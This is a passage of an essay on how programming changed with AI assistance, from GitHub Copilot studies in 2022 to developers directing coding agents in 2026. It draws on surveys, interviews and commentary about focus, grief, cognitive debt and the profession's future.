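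He also said that programmers love learning so much that it makes them hard to manage. They go home and experiment until two in the morning, then ask to use their latest discovery at work. Their boss wants the dull method the company has used for years, because it is reliable. Their temperament reminded Thompson more of novelists and poets than of other engineers.

### Writing less and checking more in 2022

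NYU Tandon's notice of the 2022 article does not quote any programmers. However, two studies from that year describe how people worked with Copilot.

Barke and colleagues found that their 20 participants switched between two ways of using Copilot. In "acceleration", the programmer already knew what to write and used Copilot to type it faster. In "exploration", the programmer was unsure how to proceed and used Copilot for ideas. Someone who had never used a charting library, for example, might describe the chart in a comment, compare several suggestions and run the most promising one. Participants spent 249 minutes exploring and 105 accelerating, partly because the researchers had included tasks with unfamiliar tools.

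Acceleration did little to disrupt concentration when suggestions were short, but suggestions of several lines forced people to stop and read. One participant, who had written Haskell for five years, wondered why they were giving Copilot's idea "the time of day" when they knew what they wanted to write. Three participants had turned Copilot off before the study because, they said, it distracted them. Friedman's design relied on programmers ignoring unhelpful suggestions, which these three evidently could not do.

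Exploration changed the work more. Programmers usually write comments to explain finished code, but here they wrote them as instructions to Copilot and often deleted them afterward. One participant joked about becoming "a guy who comments" instead of a developer. Another enjoyed reviewing code instead of writing it, but reviewing was difficult when something went wrong. In one participant's program, Copilot's code opened a file as read-only, so the program failed when writing to it. The participant spent a long time adding unrelated code and never found the cause.

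A participant who used Copilot to work with an unfamiliar library said they could now use the library effectively but understood it no better. That is a loss for the kind of programmer Thompson described, who loves to learn.

*What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) collects blog posts and forum comments by programmers who had used such tools in their own work. Many found it hard to phrase a request. One asked Copilot to "binarize" an array (a list of values) and got the wrong code. The request worked once the programmer spelled out which value should become 1 and which 0, but by then it was close to code itself.

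Programmers also had the new burden of checking Copilot's code. It gave one developer the field name "accessTokenSecret" instead of "accessSecret", and the developer lost time looking for the mistake because the wrong name looked entirely plausible. A forum commenter thought the division of labor was backward and wanted a tool that caught people's errors, instead of one that wrote code and left people to catch its errors. Other programmers had come to depend on Copilot, especially for repetitive code. One admitted that it let them be "much lazier" about learning the details of programming languages.

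GitHub marketed Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". In pair programming, two people share a task, with one typing while the other plans. Sarkar and colleagues found the comparison superficial, because much of the benefit of pairing seems to come from having to explain decisions aloud, which nobody has to do with Copilot. They also rejected a comparison with compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, because programmers had to read Copilot's output but can rely on a compiler without reading what it produces. They concluded that working with Copilot was a distinct way of programming. Their evidence shows what could happen, but not how often, since people who post about a tool probably have stronger opinions than those who don't.

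### Directing agents in 2026

Thompson described a much larger change in an interview with the news site Vox in March 2026, after speaking to about 75 developers. They were now directing teams of coding agents and could try many versions of an idea. Larger wins had replaced the small ones of programming by hand. A minority strongly opposed the change.

Testing helps explain why developers were willing to hand over so much work to AI. Willison (2026) told Thompson in an interview for his New York Times Magazine feature that programmers "have it easy" compared with lawyers. An agent can run its code to see whether it works, but there is no automatic way to check a legal brief for things the AI has made up. In 2022, programmers using Copilot had to run the code themselves. Tests still miss some faults, such as the half-used warning function in the FrontierCode example.

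The new work seems to need a different kind of attention. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison said that interruptions now disrupt him much less, but that working with agents was exhausting. According to Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, Willison runs four agents at once on different problems and is worn out by about 11 in the morning. He has to keep moving between them, whereas Thompson's programmer of 2025 spent hours getting one structure into their head and then tried to stay focused on it.

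A survey from the summer of 2026 suggests that others feel this too. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people who program with AI, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements twice, once for programming with AI and once for without. The table shows average agreement with eight of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

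| Statement (shortened) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I enter a state of deep focus | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I control the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I switch between tasks | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
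| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |

All the differences except the last two are statistically significant. The drop in deep focus fits Willison's account well, because Thompson described deep focus as central to the craft.

The result for writing original code is harder to interpret. The average rating barely changed, but 20 people gave a higher rating with AI, 16 gave a lower one and 12 gave the same one. They may have differed on whether to count code that an agent wrote for them as their own.

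Mali and colleagues surveyed volunteers and relied on their memories of working without AI, so the survey measures how people perceive the change rather than how they spend their workday. It also does not separate agents from simpler tools.

### Who loses what

The technology writer Anil Dash, another of Thompson's interviewees, thinks the effect depends on why someone became a programmer. *What do coders do after AI?* (Dash, 2026) describes a large group who chose programming as a stable, well-paid job and a smaller, more visible group who do it as a vocation. People in the smaller group often started as children and still program on nights and weekends. They closely resemble the programmers in Thompson's 2025 account.

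Dash expects both groups to suffer. Those in it for the job mostly write standard business code, which agents can produce very cheaply, so he expects employers to cut their positions. Learning another programming language in the evenings will not protect them, because agents can write that one too. Those with a vocation may keep their jobs but find the work unrecognizable. After decades of learning to write elegant or unusually fast code, they now describe what they want and test what the agents produce. Dash compares this to conducting an orchestra after years of playing the violin, and he describes the feeling as grief.

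This is in tension with Dash's remark, quoted by Thompson, that AI takes the soulful part out of creative work and leaves the drudgery, but does the opposite in programming. For the people Dash is grieving with, writing the code was the soulful part. The two statements can both be true if programmers disagree about which part is drudgery.

Programmers seem to disagree, but there is a pattern in which tasks they want to automate. Mali and colleagues cite a survey in which 481 programmers most wanted to hand over writing tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least. They most enjoyed building new features and were least willing to give that up. An autocomplete tool leaves much of the feature-building to the programmer, but an agent can take over all of it.

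The programmer Les Orchard makes a similar distinction in *Grief and the AI Split*, which Willison quotes on his blog. Orchard separates people who love the craft from people who just want to make the software work. Before AI, the two groups used the same tools and made the same products, so nobody could tell them apart, but now they can choose different ways of working.

Interviews about autonomy at work suggest that programmers can lose something to AI even if they don't enjoy writing code. In *Will AI replace coders*, Vredenburgh and Wong (2026) report that programmers worried about becoming "babysitters" who only approve what an AI has produced. Even enthusiastic users who controlled their own workflow had such concerns. They wanted to take responsibility for the trade-offs in their work, which is hard to do when you neither made the work nor fully understand it.

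Experience also appears to matter. In the survey by Mali and colleagues, people who had programmed for at least five years rated AI-assisted work an average of 0.64 points lower than work without AI across all the statements, after scores for negative statements were reversed. For newer programmers, the gap was 0.10 points. Experienced programmers may have more to lose, or they may remember working without AI more clearly. Only 14 newer programmers took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

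### Who spoke to Thompson

Willison considered Thompson's 2026 feature accurate and clear. He and Dash are well placed to judge, but Thompson quoted both of them, so neither is an independent reviewer.

An engineer at Apple told Thompson that writing code by hand could be fun and fulfilling, and that having a computer do it took this away. The engineer asked to remain anonymous to avoid trouble for criticizing Apple's enthusiasm for AI. Willison saw a problem in this request, which he took as a sign that companies may be silencing an unknown number of critics. If so, the opposed minority is probably larger than it looked from Thompson's interviews, although offering anonymity would have persuaded some people to talk who otherwise would have refused.

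Some opposition may also rest on expectation rather than experience. Nine of the people who replied to Mali and colleagues had never programmed with AI, and they expected it to make the work much worse than users reported. For instance, they predicted a large drop in finding and fixing bugs, where users saw almost no change. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, and some may avoid AI because they have good reasons to dislike it.

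Rank is another source of bias. Srinivasa Desikan argues that the most widely read accounts come from the top of the profession, from companies selling the tools and engineers with the most to gain. Willison, for example, chooses his own hours and projects. Srinivasa Desikan quotes a newspaper interview with a junior engineer in San Francisco who felt like "basically a proxy to Claude Code", Anthropic's coding agent, because he passed his manager's instructions on to it. He grieved that anyone could now do what he had spent years learning.

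Thompson's interviews are good evidence of how developers were using agents and why they liked or disliked them, but not of how many held each view. Suppose 15 of 75 developers, or 20 percent, were strongly opposed. Even if Thompson had picked the 75 at random, the true share among all developers could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. Journalists do not choose interviewees at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

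### Thompson's forecasts

Thompson told Vox that programming would not end within five years. The forecast runs to 2031, and whether it proves correct may depend on what counts as programming. Typing code by hand could become rare while people still decide what a program should do and take responsibility for the result.

The layoffs are weak evidence against Thompson's view. KUOW reported that more than 700,000 tech workers had been laid off over four years, but that most of the layoffs were believed to be caused by overhiring during the pandemic and rising interest rates. Dash, who is much angrier about the layoffs, agrees that many companies use AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted to make.

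Thompson's feature also raised the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to produce increases demand so much that total use of the resources needed to make it rises. If agents halve the time programmers need for each piece of software and customers then want three times as much software, the total work for programmers grows by half. If customers want only 50 percent more, it shrinks by a quarter. Whether the optimism Willison noticed among Thompson's developers is justified therefore depends partly on how much demand for software grows, which developers are not especially well placed to know.

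Thompson also judged that complex work still requires an understanding of the code. Srinivasa Desikan gives an example from the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, who taught a student team that got stuck seven or eight weeks into building a product. The students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something, and nobody could explain the design. Storey calls this gap between a system and its team's understanding of it "cognitive debt". One student team is weak evidence, but experienced programmers also reported losing track of their code more often with AI.

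Thompson's judgment looks right for 2026, and it will hold for as long as somebody has to find the mistakes that agents make. The best objection is that programmers have stopped needing to understand things before. Few of them read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and complex software has not suffered for it. But programmers trust compilers because they are almost perfectly reliable, and Sarkar and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that AI tools differ in this respect. Agents are far better than Copilot was then, but they still make mistakes that pass ordinary tests.

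He also suggested that cheap software may become disposable. Dash describes agents already doing something like this when they throw away bad code and write more until something runs. A whole program could be disposable too if someone needed it only once, for example to sort the replies to a wedding invitation, because nobody would have to understand it a year later. A bank could not treat its payment system like that, because customers' records have to survive every change to the code.
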